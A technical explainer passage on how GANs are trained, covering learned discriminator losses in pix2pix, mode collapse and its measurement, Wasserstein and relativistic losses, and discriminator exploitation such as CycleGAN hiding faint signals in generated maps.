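Portilla and Simoncelli sorted their failed textures by hand and wrote a statistic for the missing feature. The discriminator automates this process. Each update adjusts its parameters to better detect whatever currently separates generated images from real ones, so nobody has to identify the fault or find a formula for it.

With the discriminator's outputs at 0.36 and 0.83, the generator can lower its loss by making fewer portraits smile. If the discriminator then stayed fixed, the generator would keep reducing the number of smiles until it produced only unsmiling portraits, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence would rise from 0.10 to 0.22. The loss correctly indicated that too many portraits were smiling, but not how many should be.

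Updating the discriminator corrects this. Once only 30% of the generated portraits smile, its best outputs are 0.63 for a smile and 0.42 for a straight face, so training now pushes the generator to produce more smiles. When exactly half smile, both outputs are 0.5 and this push disappears. If generated portraits still have mismatched reflections in the eyes, the discriminator can then learn that remaining difference.

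The discriminator's criteria may change within a few thousand training steps, whereas a hand-specified loss penalises the same features throughout training, whether or not the generator still gets them wrong. People also can't read the discriminator's criteria like a written list, because they exist only as network parameters.

### The pix2pix comparison

In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016), Isola, Zhu and colleagues argued for learning the loss. Their system, pix2pix, turns one kind of image into another, such as a map into an aerial photograph or a greyscale picture into a colour one. At the time, researchers still put a lot of work into designing a loss by hand for each such task. Isola and colleagues wanted to specify only that the output should be indistinguishable from reality, and have a discriminator learn a loss that serves this goal.

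In "Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks", the discriminator receives both the input and the output, so it can penalise a realistic photograph that doesn't match its input. The generator's objective adds this adversarial loss to the absolute pixel error, which has a weight of 100. The paper compares different combinations of losses on street scenes, where the generator has to turn a map that labels each region as road, car, building and so on into a matching photograph. A separate network trained on real street photographs then tries to recover the labels from the generated photograph.

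| Training loss | Pixels labelled correctly | Overlap with correct regions (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel error only | 42% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial only, discriminator doesn't see the map | 22% | 0.01 |
| Adversarial only, discriminator sees the map | 57% | 0.16 |
| Pixel error and adversarial, discriminator doesn't see the map | 64% | 0.15 |
| Pixel error and adversarial, discriminator sees the map | 66% | 0.17 |
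| Real photographs | 80% | 0.21 |

Pixel error alone gave blurred, greyish pictures, since the median of several plausible colours tends to be dull. An adversarial loss that used the map gave much sharper pictures but sometimes added visual artefacts, which adding the pixel error reduced. When the loss used neither the map nor the pixel error, the generator produced nearly the same street for every input. That picture could look realistic, but nothing in the loss required it to match the map.

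These scores measure how recognisable the contents are, so Isola and colleagues also asked people to judge the images. About 50 participants per method saw a real and a generated image for one second each and had to pick the fake. Perfect imitations would fool them half the time. Aerial photographs generated from maps with the combined loss fooled them in 18.9% of trials, against 0.8% for pixel error alone. For maps generated from photographs, the figures were 6.1% and 2.8%, not a significant difference. Small errors may be easier to see in the straight lines of a map.

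The learned loss didn't give the best results on every task. In colouring greyscale photographs, pix2pix fooled people in 22.5% of trials, while a system built for that task fooled them in 27.8%. In labelling street photographs, training with pixel error alone got 86% of pixels right, the adversarial loss alone 74%, and both together 83%. A photograph has more or less one correct labelling, so there are few plausible answers to average and little for a discriminator to improve. The discriminator also led the generator to add small objects that weren't in the photograph.

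### What people still choose

Isola and colleagues argued from their results that researchers may no longer need to design losses by hand, but people still make several choices that determine what the discriminator can learn.

Developers choose the real examples, and so define what counts as realistic. The discriminator penalises blur only because the training photographs are sharp. Collecting examples can still be much easier than writing rules. For example, the pix2pix generator for building façades gave decent results after training on only 400 images.

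People also choose the discriminator's architecture, which limits the differences it can detect. The pix2pix discriminator judges small square patches separately and averages the results. Isola and colleagues compared several patch sizes on the street scenes, always including the pixel error:

- With single pixels, 39% of the labels were correct. The discriminator could compare only colours, so a bus that had been grey became red, but edges stayed blurred.
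- With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, 65% were correct and the pictures were sharp, though they showed a repeating tile pattern.
- With patches of 70 × 70, 66% were correct and there was less tiling.
- With a discriminator that covered the whole image, only 42% were correct, perhaps because such a large network is harder to train.

A patch discriminator assumes that pixels more than a patch apart are independent, as many texture models do, and Isola and colleagues describe theirs as a kind of texture loss. It learns which local patterns look real, but a pixel error is needed to get their placement right. The best version of pix2pix therefore combined the learned discriminator with this hand-specified error.

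Researchers also choose what the discriminator sees and how its loss is weighted. Letting it see the label map raised the score from 22% to 57% when the generator was trained without a pixel error, but only from 64% to 66% when it was trained with one, because the pixel error already tied each photograph to its map. Isola and colleagues also halved the discriminator's loss to slow its learning relative to the generator's. They had to choose this setting because the two networks learn at the same time.

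## Why do adversarially trained generators lose variety?

Mode collapse means that a generator produces only part of the variety in its training data. A mode is a peak in the data distribution, such as one common kind of image. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that generators rarely collapse to a single output, but that partial collapse is common. Many of the images may then share the same colours or textures, or show the same dog from different angles. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) points out that losing variety can make individual samples look better, because the generator can concentrate on the most common kinds of image.

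### A chase between two networks

Suppose that half of the real portraits smile, and that the generator controls only the share s of its own portraits that smile. Against a fixed discriminator, its loss is

s log(1 − D_smiling) + (1 − s) log(1 − D_unsmiling).

This is a weighted average of two numbers, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the smaller one. The earlier scores of 0.36 and 0.83 make the two numbers −0.44 and −1.79, so a generator trained against them would stop producing smiles. The same would happen with scores of 0.50 and 0.51. As long as the discriminator stays fixed, nothing in the loss rewards variety. Metz and colleagues state the general rule that the best response to any fixed discriminator is to produce only the image with the highest score. Each generator update is therefore a partial collapse towards that image.

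If the generator switches to making only unsmiling portraits, the discriminator's best scores become 1 for smiling portraits, which are now all real, and 1/3 for unsmiling ones. The generator then does best by making only smiling portraits, which swaps the scores and restarts the cycle. Over many cycles the generator makes both kinds equally often, but once training stops, it makes only one.

Actual updates are much smaller than this, but small updates don't guarantee that the two networks settle. In the tutorial's simple example, one player controls a number x and tries to lower V = xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. Here x could be the excess of smiles among the generated portraits, and y the discriminator's penalty for a smile. The game balances at x = y = 0. But if both players follow their gradients continuously and simultaneously, x changes at the rate −y and y at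 the rate x, so the pair circles the balance point forever. With discrete steps of size η, each step multiplies the distance from the balance point by √(1 + η²), so the pair slowly spirals outward.

Metz and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained a small GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a ring. The generator moved round the ring from cluster to cluster and never gave much probability to more than one at a time.

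The generator also learns only from the images it already produces. If it makes no smiling portraits, the discriminator's high score for smiles affects it only when small changes to an unsmiling portrait also raise the score. Otherwise, the generator gets no signal for how to add smiles, even if the discriminator can detect that they are missing.

### Why the order of minimising and maximising matters

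The proof that a GAN can recover the data distribution concerns

min_G max_D V(D, G).

In this order, the generator commits to a distribution first and the discriminator then makes its best reply, so the generator does best by matching the data. The opposite order is

max_D min_G V(D, G).

Now the discriminator commits first, and the generator can reply by turning every random input into the highest-scoring image.

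In the portrait example, the discriminator's safest fixed score is 0.5 for both kinds, because with any difference the generator could produce only the higher-scoring kind. V is then −log 4, the same value as in the first order. But when everything scores 0.5, the generator does equally well with half smiles, all smiles or none, so only the first order requires the right proportions.

Ordinary training alternates small updates to the two networks, so it doesn't follow either order exactly. According to the tutorial, researchers hope it will behave like the first order, but it often behaves like the second.

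The tutorial rejects the common claim that the Jensen–Shannon divergence causes mode collapse. GANs trained to approximate other divergences collapse too, even with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the data from the model, which heavily penalises missing kinds of example. Generators also often collapse to fewer modes than the Jensen–Shannon divergence would favour. The choice of divergence, including the one behind the non-saturating loss, can therefore only partly explain mode collapse. *Parallelly Tempered Generative Adversarial Nets* (Sohn and Song, 2024) still describes the exact cause as unknown.

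### What a discriminator of limited size can detect

Even with better training, a generator could still lose variety because its discriminator is a network of limited size. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved that a discriminator with p parameters can gain an advantage of at most ε in distinguishing the data distribution from one that contains only about p/ε² examples.

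To see why, consider a generator that replays m photographs drawn at random from the real process. For a single discriminator with outputs between 0 and 1, the average output on these photographs differs from the average on the whole distribution by more than ε with a probability of at most

2 exp(−2mε²).

A network with p parameters can compute infinitely many functions, but tiny changes to its parameters hardly affect its output. A finite collection of roughly exp(p log(p/ε)) discriminators can therefore stand in for all of them. Multiplying this number by the probability above shows that the photographs probably fool every discriminator in the collection once m is larger than about

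p log(p/ε)/ε².

If the discriminator has a million parameters (p) and the tolerance (ε) is 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million, before the logarithm and constants. That is a large collection of photographs, but a tiny fraction of all possible faces. Training the discriminator on more real photographs doesn't help, because the limit comes from its number of parameters.

A discriminator therefore also applies a limited set of tests. Training can choose from far more tests than anyone could write down, but the network's size still limits what it can check. An unlimited discriminator would detect the replayed photographs, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a continuous distribution and any finite set of examples is always at its maximum. Arora and colleagues call the weaker comparison that GANs make in practice "neural net distance". They suggest that a small neural net distance could be enough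 to fool people if the human visual system is comparable to a moderately sized network.

The theorem shows that a generator with little variety can do well, but not that training will find one. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different limit. It considers every discriminator whose size grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The argument uses pseudorandom generators, which turn a short random string into a longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from true randomness. If a certain type of pseudorandom generator exists, as is widely assumed, a simple network can fool all these discriminators while its distribution remains far from the data.

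A pseudorandom generator that turns 100 random bits into 1,000 can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Those are a negligible share of the total, but far too many for anyone to notice a repeat. The result is therefore stronger evidence that GANs may not learn the exact distribution than that their pictures will look repetitive.

### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for repetition in trained generators. Repeats in a small batch can show roughly how many different images a generator can produce, without anyone having to look through them all. A batch of 38 images contains 703 different pairs. If a generator chooses from 1,000 equally likely images, each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, so a batch contains about 0.7 matching pairs on average and has about a 51% chance of at least one repeat. The same calculation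 explains why two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday.

Generated images are rarely identical pixel for pixel, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. For each batch, a program picked out the 20 most similar pairs, and a person checked whether any were effectively the same picture. To get a rough upper estimate of the number of distinct images, they squared the batch size at which about half of the batches contained a duplicate. For the 1,000 images above, this would give 38², or 1,444.

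| Generator and subject | Batch size for a repeat about half the time | Square of batch size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DCGAN, celebrity faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| MIX+DCGAN, celebrity faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, celebrity faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cars or frogs | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN, cats or trucks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Stacked GAN, horses | 200 | 40,000 |
| Stacked GAN, dogs | 300 | 90,000 |
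| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships | 500 | 250,000 |

DCGAN is an early convolutional GAN, and ALI also trains a network to map images back to random inputs. Both learned to generate faces from more than 200,000 photographs, so DCGAN seems to have had less variety than its training data. The Stacked GAN learned from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with 6,000 in each category, and its cars and frogs were less varied than the pictures in those categories. The generated duplicates looked quite different from the closest training photographs, so the generators were not simply copying their training data.

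MIX+DCGAN combines three DCGANs. Arora and colleagues had proposed this approach after proving that a mixture of enough generators can fool any discriminator of a given size. With five generators and five discriminators, the approach raised the Inception score on CIFAR-10 from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single DCGAN with about as many parameters scored 7.34. However, the birthday test showed no extra variety in the faces that MIX+DCGAN generated.

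Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight different sizes. The estimated number of images grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. This fits the theory, although they called it a crude first test.

The birthday test has several weaknesses. If a generator produces one image 10% of the time but is otherwise extremely varied, a batch of 20 has about a 61% chance of containing that image at least twice, so the test would greatly underestimate the number of distinct images. Arora and Zhang reply that such an imbalance would itself be a failure. The test also needs sharp images, so they couldn't use it on variational autoencoders, an older kind of generative model, whose blur made it hard to tell whether two faces were the same. In bedrooms generated by a DCGAN, the most similar pairs shared a corrupted noise pattern, while the closest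 clean pairs did not look alike.

Tang (2020), in *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets*, calls the test rather restrictive for continuous data and suggests that variety may also be low because the generator has too few random inputs to cover all the ways real images vary. To rule this out, Tang trained GANs on artificial data with 1,024 dimensions, using 1,024 random inputs and an unlimited supply of examples. Some parameter settings would have matched the data exactly, but training failed to find them. Limited data and too few random inputs therefore do not fully explain why GANs miss the data distribution.

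### Which objects generators leave out

The birthday test estimates how much variety a generator has, but doesn't identify what is missing. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, used a network that labels each pixel as one of 336 kinds of object to compare 10,000 generated scenes with 10,000 real ones. A Progressive GAN trained on church scenes produced too few people, cars and fences. The version trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several kinds of furniture.

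Bau and colleagues summarised these differences with a version of FID that replaces Inception features with the number of pixels each kind of object covers. On bedrooms, the older WGAN-GP scored 428.4, Progressive GAN 85.2 and StyleGAN 22.6, while two samples of real photographs differed by 5.57. WGAN-GP made too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN matched those much better but still made too few doors, wardrobes and people.

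Bau and colleagues tested whether the counts were low because the generator drew people too badly for the labelling network to recognise them. They took photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest image that the later layers of the generator could produce. Those layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, so if they cannot reproduce an object, neither can the generator. The search recovered generated images almost perfectly, so a poor search is unlikely to explain the differences between real photographs and their reconstructions. Large human figures were usually absent from these reconstructions, which showed that the generator had omitted them rather than drawn them badly.

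An empty churchyard can look real, while a distorted person is an obvious fault, so a generator that draws people badly can improve its score by leaving them out. But this doesn't explain which objects disappear. Bau and colleagues point out that the generator was more likely to omit people than fountains, even though people were more common in the church photographs, and they leave the reason open.

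### Judging several images together

In 2016 Salimans and colleagues let the discriminator compare each image with a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones. If the image's features inside the network are unusually close to those of other generated images, the discriminator can mark it as fake. Collapse then raises the generator's loss even when each image looks real.

The tutorial reports that this worked well, although small changes to the features made it much less effective. It reduced mode collapse enough to make other faults more obvious, such as animals with the wrong number of legs.

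Researchers often measure mode coverage with Stacked MNIST, whose images each combine three handwritten digits. The 1,000 possible combinations are equally common, and a separate network identifies the digits to count how many combinations a generator produces. A simpler method of judging batches gives the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch vary. In a test of a small Progressive GAN, this raised the count only from 857 to 881. PacGAN, whose discriminator judges several images together, reached 992.

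Small batches make it harder to detect that a generator omits something rare. If people appear in 5% of real scenes, a batch of ten real scenes contains no people about 60% of the time, so a batch from a generator that never draws people would often look normal in this respect.

### Looking ahead

Metz and colleagues instead changed what the generator learns from. Before each generator update, their unrolled GAN simulates K updates to the discriminator and uses the resulting discriminator to calculate the generator's loss:

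f_K(θ_G, θ_D) = f(θ_G, θ_D^K(θ_G, θ_D)).

Here θ_G and θ_D are the parameters of the generator and discriminator, f is the usual GAN objective, and θ_D^K is the discriminator's parameters after the K simulated updates. Because θ_D^K depends on the generator, the gradient has two parts. The first is how a change to the images affects their scores, and the second is how the discriminator would respond to that change. In the portrait example, the second part accounts for the drop in score that would soon follow if the generator switched entirely to unsmiling portraits.

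Just training the discriminator for K extra steps would leave out the second part. Looking ahead pushes the generator to spread out its samples before the discriminator has penalised its current output. With ten simulated steps, the generator covered all eight clusters in the ring.

The benefit was smaller on the 1,000 digit combinations. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the average number of combinations produced rose from about 31 without looking ahead to 65 with one simulated step, 236 with five and 327 with ten. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the averages for the same four settings were 628, 524, 732 and 817. Doubling the discriminator's size without looking ahead helped more than looking ten steps ahead with the smaller one, which again suggests that capacity matters. The method also needs extra computation for every generator update, and at the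 time of the tutorial nobody had scaled it up to ImageNet.

### The Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein GANs (WGANs) replace the probability that an image is real with an unrestricted score. The discriminator, which papers on this method usually call a critic, tries to raise

E_x[D(x)] − E_z[D(G(z))].

In a Wasserstein GAN, the critic's scores for two images can differ by no more than the distance between the images. If the critic could compute every function that meets this condition, the largest possible gap between its average scores for real and generated images would equal the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The limit on score differences keeps the gradient from vanishing, so the generator can keep learning from a well-trained critic.

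As Tang explains, the first version enforced the condition by limiting the size of each network weight, which caused training problems. WGAN-GP replaced this limit with the penalty

λ E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²],

where x̂ is a point between a real and a generated image, ∇D(x̂) shows how the score changes with each pixel, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It pushes the slope of the score towards 1.

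The Wasserstein loss doesn't remove the causes of mode collapse. For a fixed critic, the generator still does best by producing only the highest-scoring image. Arora and colleagues point out that a critic of limited size measures only a neural net distance, so it can still miss a lack of variety. In one comparison, WGAN-GP covered 959 of the 1,000 digit combinations, but it matched the objects in bedroom images far worse than StyleGAN. StyleGAN also had a newer architecture, so the bedroom comparison is weak evidence about the Wasserstein loss alone.

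Sohn and Song start with a Wasserstein loss but train the generator on several smoothed versions of the data as well as the original. They show that the discriminator's gradients become noisier when the examples the generator misses are far from those it produces, and that smoothing, which brings separate peaks closer together, reduces this noise.

### Paired comparisons and gradient penalties

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combined two older ideas in a system called R3GAN. Its discriminator compares a generated image with a real one instead of judging each separately. If a higher score means more realistic, the two networks compete over

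L = E_{x,z}[−log(1 + exp(−(D(x) − D(G(z)))))].

The discriminator learns to raise L by scoring the real image in each pair higher than the generated one, while the generator learns to lower L by narrowing or reversing the difference. L is called a relativistic loss because it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

Huang and colleagues argue that the ordinary loss lets the generator move all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake, wherever that is easiest. Pairing real and fake images in the loss keeps a boundary near each real image, so the generator can't leave any out. Their paper cites a 2020 proof by Sun and colleagues that the ordinary loss can have a vast number of local minima where the generator has dropped modes, while the paired loss has none.

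An example with two real photographs, A and B, shows such a minimum. Suppose the generator produces two copies of A, and the discriminator can give any image any score. With the best discriminator, V is −0.95. If one copy moves away from A towards B, V first rises to −0.69, and it falls to −1.39 only when the copy reaches B. Training that always lowers the loss would therefore never leave A. Now suppose the loss instead pairs each generated image with a fixed real one, and the moving copy is paired with B. L stays at −0.35 as the copy moves from A towards B, so nothing pushes it back, and L falls to −0.69 when the copy reaches B.

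The absence of a barrier in this example depends on the fixed partners. If L averages over every possible pair, as in the formula above, it rises from −0.35 to −0.17 before falling to −0.69, so the barrier returns. Even with pairing, the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is still to produce only the single highest-scoring image. The theoretical case that pairing prevents mode dropping is therefore weaker than Huang and colleagues' description suggests.

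They also acknowledge that the existence of a downhill path doesn't mean gradient descent will find it, and prove that the paired loss alone doesn't always converge. They therefore add two penalties to the discriminator's training:

R₁ = (γ/2) E_x[‖∇D(x)‖²]

R₂ = (γ/2) E_z[‖∇D(G(z))‖²].

R₁ penalises steep slopes in the discriminator's score around real images, and R₂ does the same around generated ones. Once the generator matches the data, the score should be flat so that it doesn't push the generator away again, but WGAN-GP's penalty still encourages a slope of 1.

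In the game V = xy, such a penalty can stop the chase. Subtracting (γ/2)y² from the second player's objective makes y change at the rate x − γy instead of x, so the pair spirals in towards the balance point. Huang and colleagues proved a similar result for the paired loss with either penalty, but only when training starts close enough to the solution.

They then tested each part on the 1,000 digit combinations, using the same small networks:

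| Loss | With R₁ only | With R₁ and R₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Training failed | 693 combinations |
| Paired | Training failed | 1,000 combinations |

Using both penalties made training stable. Pairing then recovered the missing combinations and brought their frequencies closer to equal, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 0.93 to 0.08. This is good evidence that the paired loss helps in practice. But the 1,000 combinations are equally common and easy to identify, unlike the people in Bau and colleagues' church scenes, and some other GANs also produced all 1,000.

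For photographs, Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2, removed its special training techniques, and then added the new loss and a more modern architecture. After equally short training runs on FFHQ faces, StyleGAN2 had an FID of 7.52 and the stripped version 12.46. The new loss lowered the stripped version's FID only to 11.65, and the architectural changes then lowered it to 7.05. The loss contributed little directly to image quality, although Huang and colleagues say its stability made the other changes possible.

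With full training, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on FFHQ, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Its recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generated images cover, was 0.49 against 0.43. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL had a slightly better FID than R3GAN (1.85 against 1.96) but a lower recall (0.47 against 0.57), so FID alone would not have shown the difference in variety. On small ImageNet images, R3GAN's recall was 0.59, compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

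Later work is mixed on how easy these losses are to train. *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) found relativistic GANs generally less stable than Wasserstein GANs, but it used an older relativistic loss and the DCGAN architecture, so it didn't test R3GAN's full method. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) trained a GAN baseline using Huang and colleagues' recommendations, but still had to tune the penalty's strength and schedule, settling on a strength that fell from 0.05 to 0.005 during training.

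Other researchers have used the method for new purposes. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses it to generate embryo images, and *GAS* (2025) uses its loss to help diffusion models produce images in fewer steps. *AgentGarten* (2026) adds the paired loss and both penalties to another training objective. These applications show the method is useful outside the original experiments, but none of the papers separately tests whether pairing prevents mode dropping.

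## How can a generator satisfy the discriminator without being realistic?

A generator can cover all the variety in its data and still produce images with artifacts that no real image has. In discriminator exploitation, the generator raises its score by using a weakness in the discriminator instead of making its output more realistic. Language and music models exploit their learned rewards in similar ways.

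The discriminator may miss a flaw in the generator's output, or detect it too weakly to affect the score. It may no longer penalise a flaw that it penalised earlier in training. It may also rely on a shortcut, a feature that separates its training examples but has little to do with realism. For instance, a discriminator trained on only a few hundred real photographs can memorise them and reject every other image, however realistic.

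### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give the wrong answer. Attackers usually compute the change from the network's gradient, the same information that a GAN's generator receives from the discriminator.

Suppose a discriminator's raw score for a 256 × 256 colour image is a weighted sum of the 196,608 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Changing each value by 1/256, about one brightness level, in the direction that raises the score adds 196,608 × 0.01/256, or about 7.7. If the score was −4, the estimated probability that the image is real rises from 2% to 98%. Actual discriminators are more complicated, but they behave roughly like a weighted sum for small enough changes.

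Exploiting a discriminator is harder than attacking a fixed network, because the discriminator keeps training and can learn to penalise patterns that worked earlier. The generator must also produce its patterns with the same parameters it uses for every image. Gradient penalties add to the difficulty by limiting how much a small change to an image can change the discriminator's score.

### The signal hidden in CycleGAN's maps

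The clearest example of an unregistered signal comes from CycleGAN, a 2017 system that learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph.

Two discriminators, one for each kind of image, provide the usual adversarial loss. For the map discriminator D, this is

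E_y[log D(y)] + E_x[log(1 − D(F(x)))].

It rewards maps that look like real maps, but not necessarily like maps of the right place. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss,

E_x‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + E_y‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

which is low when translating an image and then translating it back recovers the original. The developers hoped that this would make the map show what was in the photograph.

The reconstructed photographs contained details that the generated maps didn't appear to show. One reconstruction reproduced the black dots on a white roof exactly, although the map showed that area as solid grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the generated map's local contrast, they found faint variation in regions that had looked empty, but found none in real maps processed the same way.

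To see why this lowers the cycle loss, suppose a roof is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and both versions have the same map. G then receives the same input in both cases, so its average absolute error on the roof is 0.5 whatever grey it chooses. But if F brightens one pixel of the map by 1/256 whenever the roof is white, G can learn to read that pixel and reconstruct the roof without error.

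A person wouldn't see the change, but the optimal observer would detect it. If real maps never contain the brighter pixel and half of the generated ones do, the total variation distance is 0.5. So hiding information makes the cycle loss very low but still raises the adversarial loss, though only slightly if the discriminator hardly responds to the mark.

The cycle loss therefore rewarded the generator for hiding information in the maps, and the adversarial loss on maps failed to prevent this. Chu and colleagues didn't measure how the map discriminator scored the hidden pattern, so the discriminator may have failed to detect it or penalised it too weakly to outweigh the cycle loss. This is a slightly unusual case of exploitation because the pattern mainly lowered the cycle loss, while the discriminator's score stayed acceptable.

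### What happens when the map changes slightly

To find out where the information was, Chu and colleagues added random noise to the maps generated from 50 photographs and measured how much the reconstructions changed. The change was close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, about three brightness levels. Saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had much less effect. G therefore relied mostly on faint, high-frequency patterns, which change over very short distances, and much less on the visible map.

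They also added a tree at each of two places in a photograph of a grass field and recorded how each edit changed the map. Adding both changes to the original map produced a photograph with both trees. Adding one of the changes to an unrelated map didn't reliably produce a tree and sometimes produced artefacts. The hidden signals could therefore combine, at least when they were small, but their effect depended on the map around them.

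The last experiment used gradient descent to alter an arbitrary map until G turned it into a chosen target photograph. For virtually any starting map, a change too small to see was enough. This is an adversarial attack on G, and the cycle loss rewards F for finding such changes throughout training. The necessary change shrank as training continued, which suggests that G was becoming more sensitive to such small changes.

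*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected results from machine learning, classifies the case as collusion. The word fits in the limited sense that F and G both train to lower the same cycle loss, and one can lower it only because the other learns to read the pattern. Dharna and colleagues also use the case to point out that objectives can be exploited outside reinforcement learning.

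### Filtering out the hidden signal

A natural fix is to remove the faint pattern before the second generator receives the image. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Focus on Content not Noise* with a CycleGAN that translates between microscope images of cell nuclei and masks marking where each nucleus is. They wanted to generate images with known masks to train another network to find nuclei.

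In one severe case, the generated image contained a single visible nucleus, yet the second generator recovered a mask full of nuclei almost perfectly. Utz and colleagues explain that omitting nuclei has little effect on the discriminator because a microscope image with fewer nuclei can still look real.

Their filter breaks an image into patterns of different frequencies, as JPEG does, and sets the highest 50% of the frequency coefficients to zero. It applies only to the cycle loss, so the discriminator still receives the unfiltered image and can penalize unrealistic fine detail. They compared the filter with two earlier fixes, a denoising network and random noise. For each version, they trained a network on the generated images and reconstructed masks, then tested it on real images from a varied public collection.

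| Change to CycleGAN | Precision | Recall | F1, looser test | F1, stricter test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.3% | 63.7% | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 94.0% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 67.4% |
| Denoising network | 92.3% | 62.8% | 74.7% | 62.4% |
| Random noise | 87.0% | 39.8% | 50.3% | 44.5% |

Precision is the share of detections that were correct, recall is the share of real nuclei that the network found, and F1 combines the two. Precision and recall are reported for the looser test; the stricter test requires the detected outline to match more closely. The figures are averages of three runs, and the results with random noise varied widely between runs. On a second, more uniform collection, which had less hidden information to remove, the filter raised F1 on the looser test by only two points, from 92.1% to 94.1%.

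With the filter, the reconstructed mask closely matched the generated image, so the hidden message appeared to be gone. But the image still didn't match the original mask. Although the filter stopped the second generator from recovering invisible nuclei, it didn't make the first generator draw them all. Utz and colleagues worked around this by pairing each image with its reconstructed mask. With the denoising network, some nuclei in the reconstructed masks were still missing from the images.

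The filter is also a hand-specified rule that assumes the message is in the high frequencies. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel to hold the photograph's details, so the visible channels wouldn't need to carry them, but they left this for future work.

### Frequency traces and the search for their cause

Faint high-frequency patterns also appear in GANs without a cycle loss. By 2021 several groups had found that generated images were easy to identify from their spectra, which record how strong each frequency is. In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) used a simple classifier restricted to the top quarter of the frequency range. It distinguished StyleGAN2's faces from FFHQ photographs with 99% accuracy, although the generator had an FID of only 2.8. By the earlier formula, that accuracy would imply a total variation distance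 of about 0.98 or more, but the test used only about 200 images.

Most researchers blamed the generator's upsampling, which enlarges a small grid of values into a full image. Others blamed the discriminator's downsampling, which shrinks its grids and may lose detail. Schwarz and colleagues tested each network separately.

In one experiment, the generator was trained without a discriminator to reproduce ten given images, using squared pixel error. Some of the images were artificial, with equally strong patterns at a low and a high frequency. With bilinear upsampling, which fills new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours, the generator struggled with the high frequency throughout training. When new pixels were copied from the nearest existing pixel, it learned the high frequency more slowly than the low one but eventually matched both. Inserting zeros between pixels let it learn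 both at about the same speed, but left a faint checkerboard pattern.

Adding a loss on the logarithm of the spectrum, which penalises errors in weak frequencies more heavily, removed the checkerboard. The generator could therefore correct the pattern when the objective penalised it, so upsampling alone couldn't explain the traces.

To test the discriminator, they removed the generator and used the discriminator's gradients to adjust the pixels of ten images directly. The low and high frequencies in the artificial images improved at about the same speed, so the discriminator could detect high frequencies. It had trouble with weak frequencies anywhere in the spectrum. High frequencies are usually weak in natural photographs, which makes the discriminator seem insensitive to fine detail in general.

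Every downsampling method tested also left artefacts in the images. A plain network without downsampling did better on this small task, but such networks don't scale easily to large images. The evidence therefore suggests that both networks contribute to the problem. Upsampling determines which artefacts the generator tends to produce, and a weak training signal from the discriminator lets them remain.

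The most effective repair they tested was a second discriminator that receives only the spectrum, averaged over all directions. They added it to finished StyleGAN2 models and continued training:

| Images | Classifier accuracy before | Classifier accuracy after | FID before | FID after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cats | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Dogs | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| FFHQ faces | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

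Accuracy stayed above the 50% expected from guessing, so the traces weakened but didn't disappear. FID got worse in every case. One problem is that very different images can share the same averaged spectrum, so matching it doesn't ensure that an image looks right.

These experiments used GANs from 2021 and earlier, so they don't show how strong the traces are in newer generators. StyleGAN3, also from 2021, dealt with a related fault in which texture stuck to fixed pixel positions as an object moved. The generator's layers had learned to use high-frequency signals, so StyleGAN3 added low-pass filters between them.

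### StyleGAN's droplets

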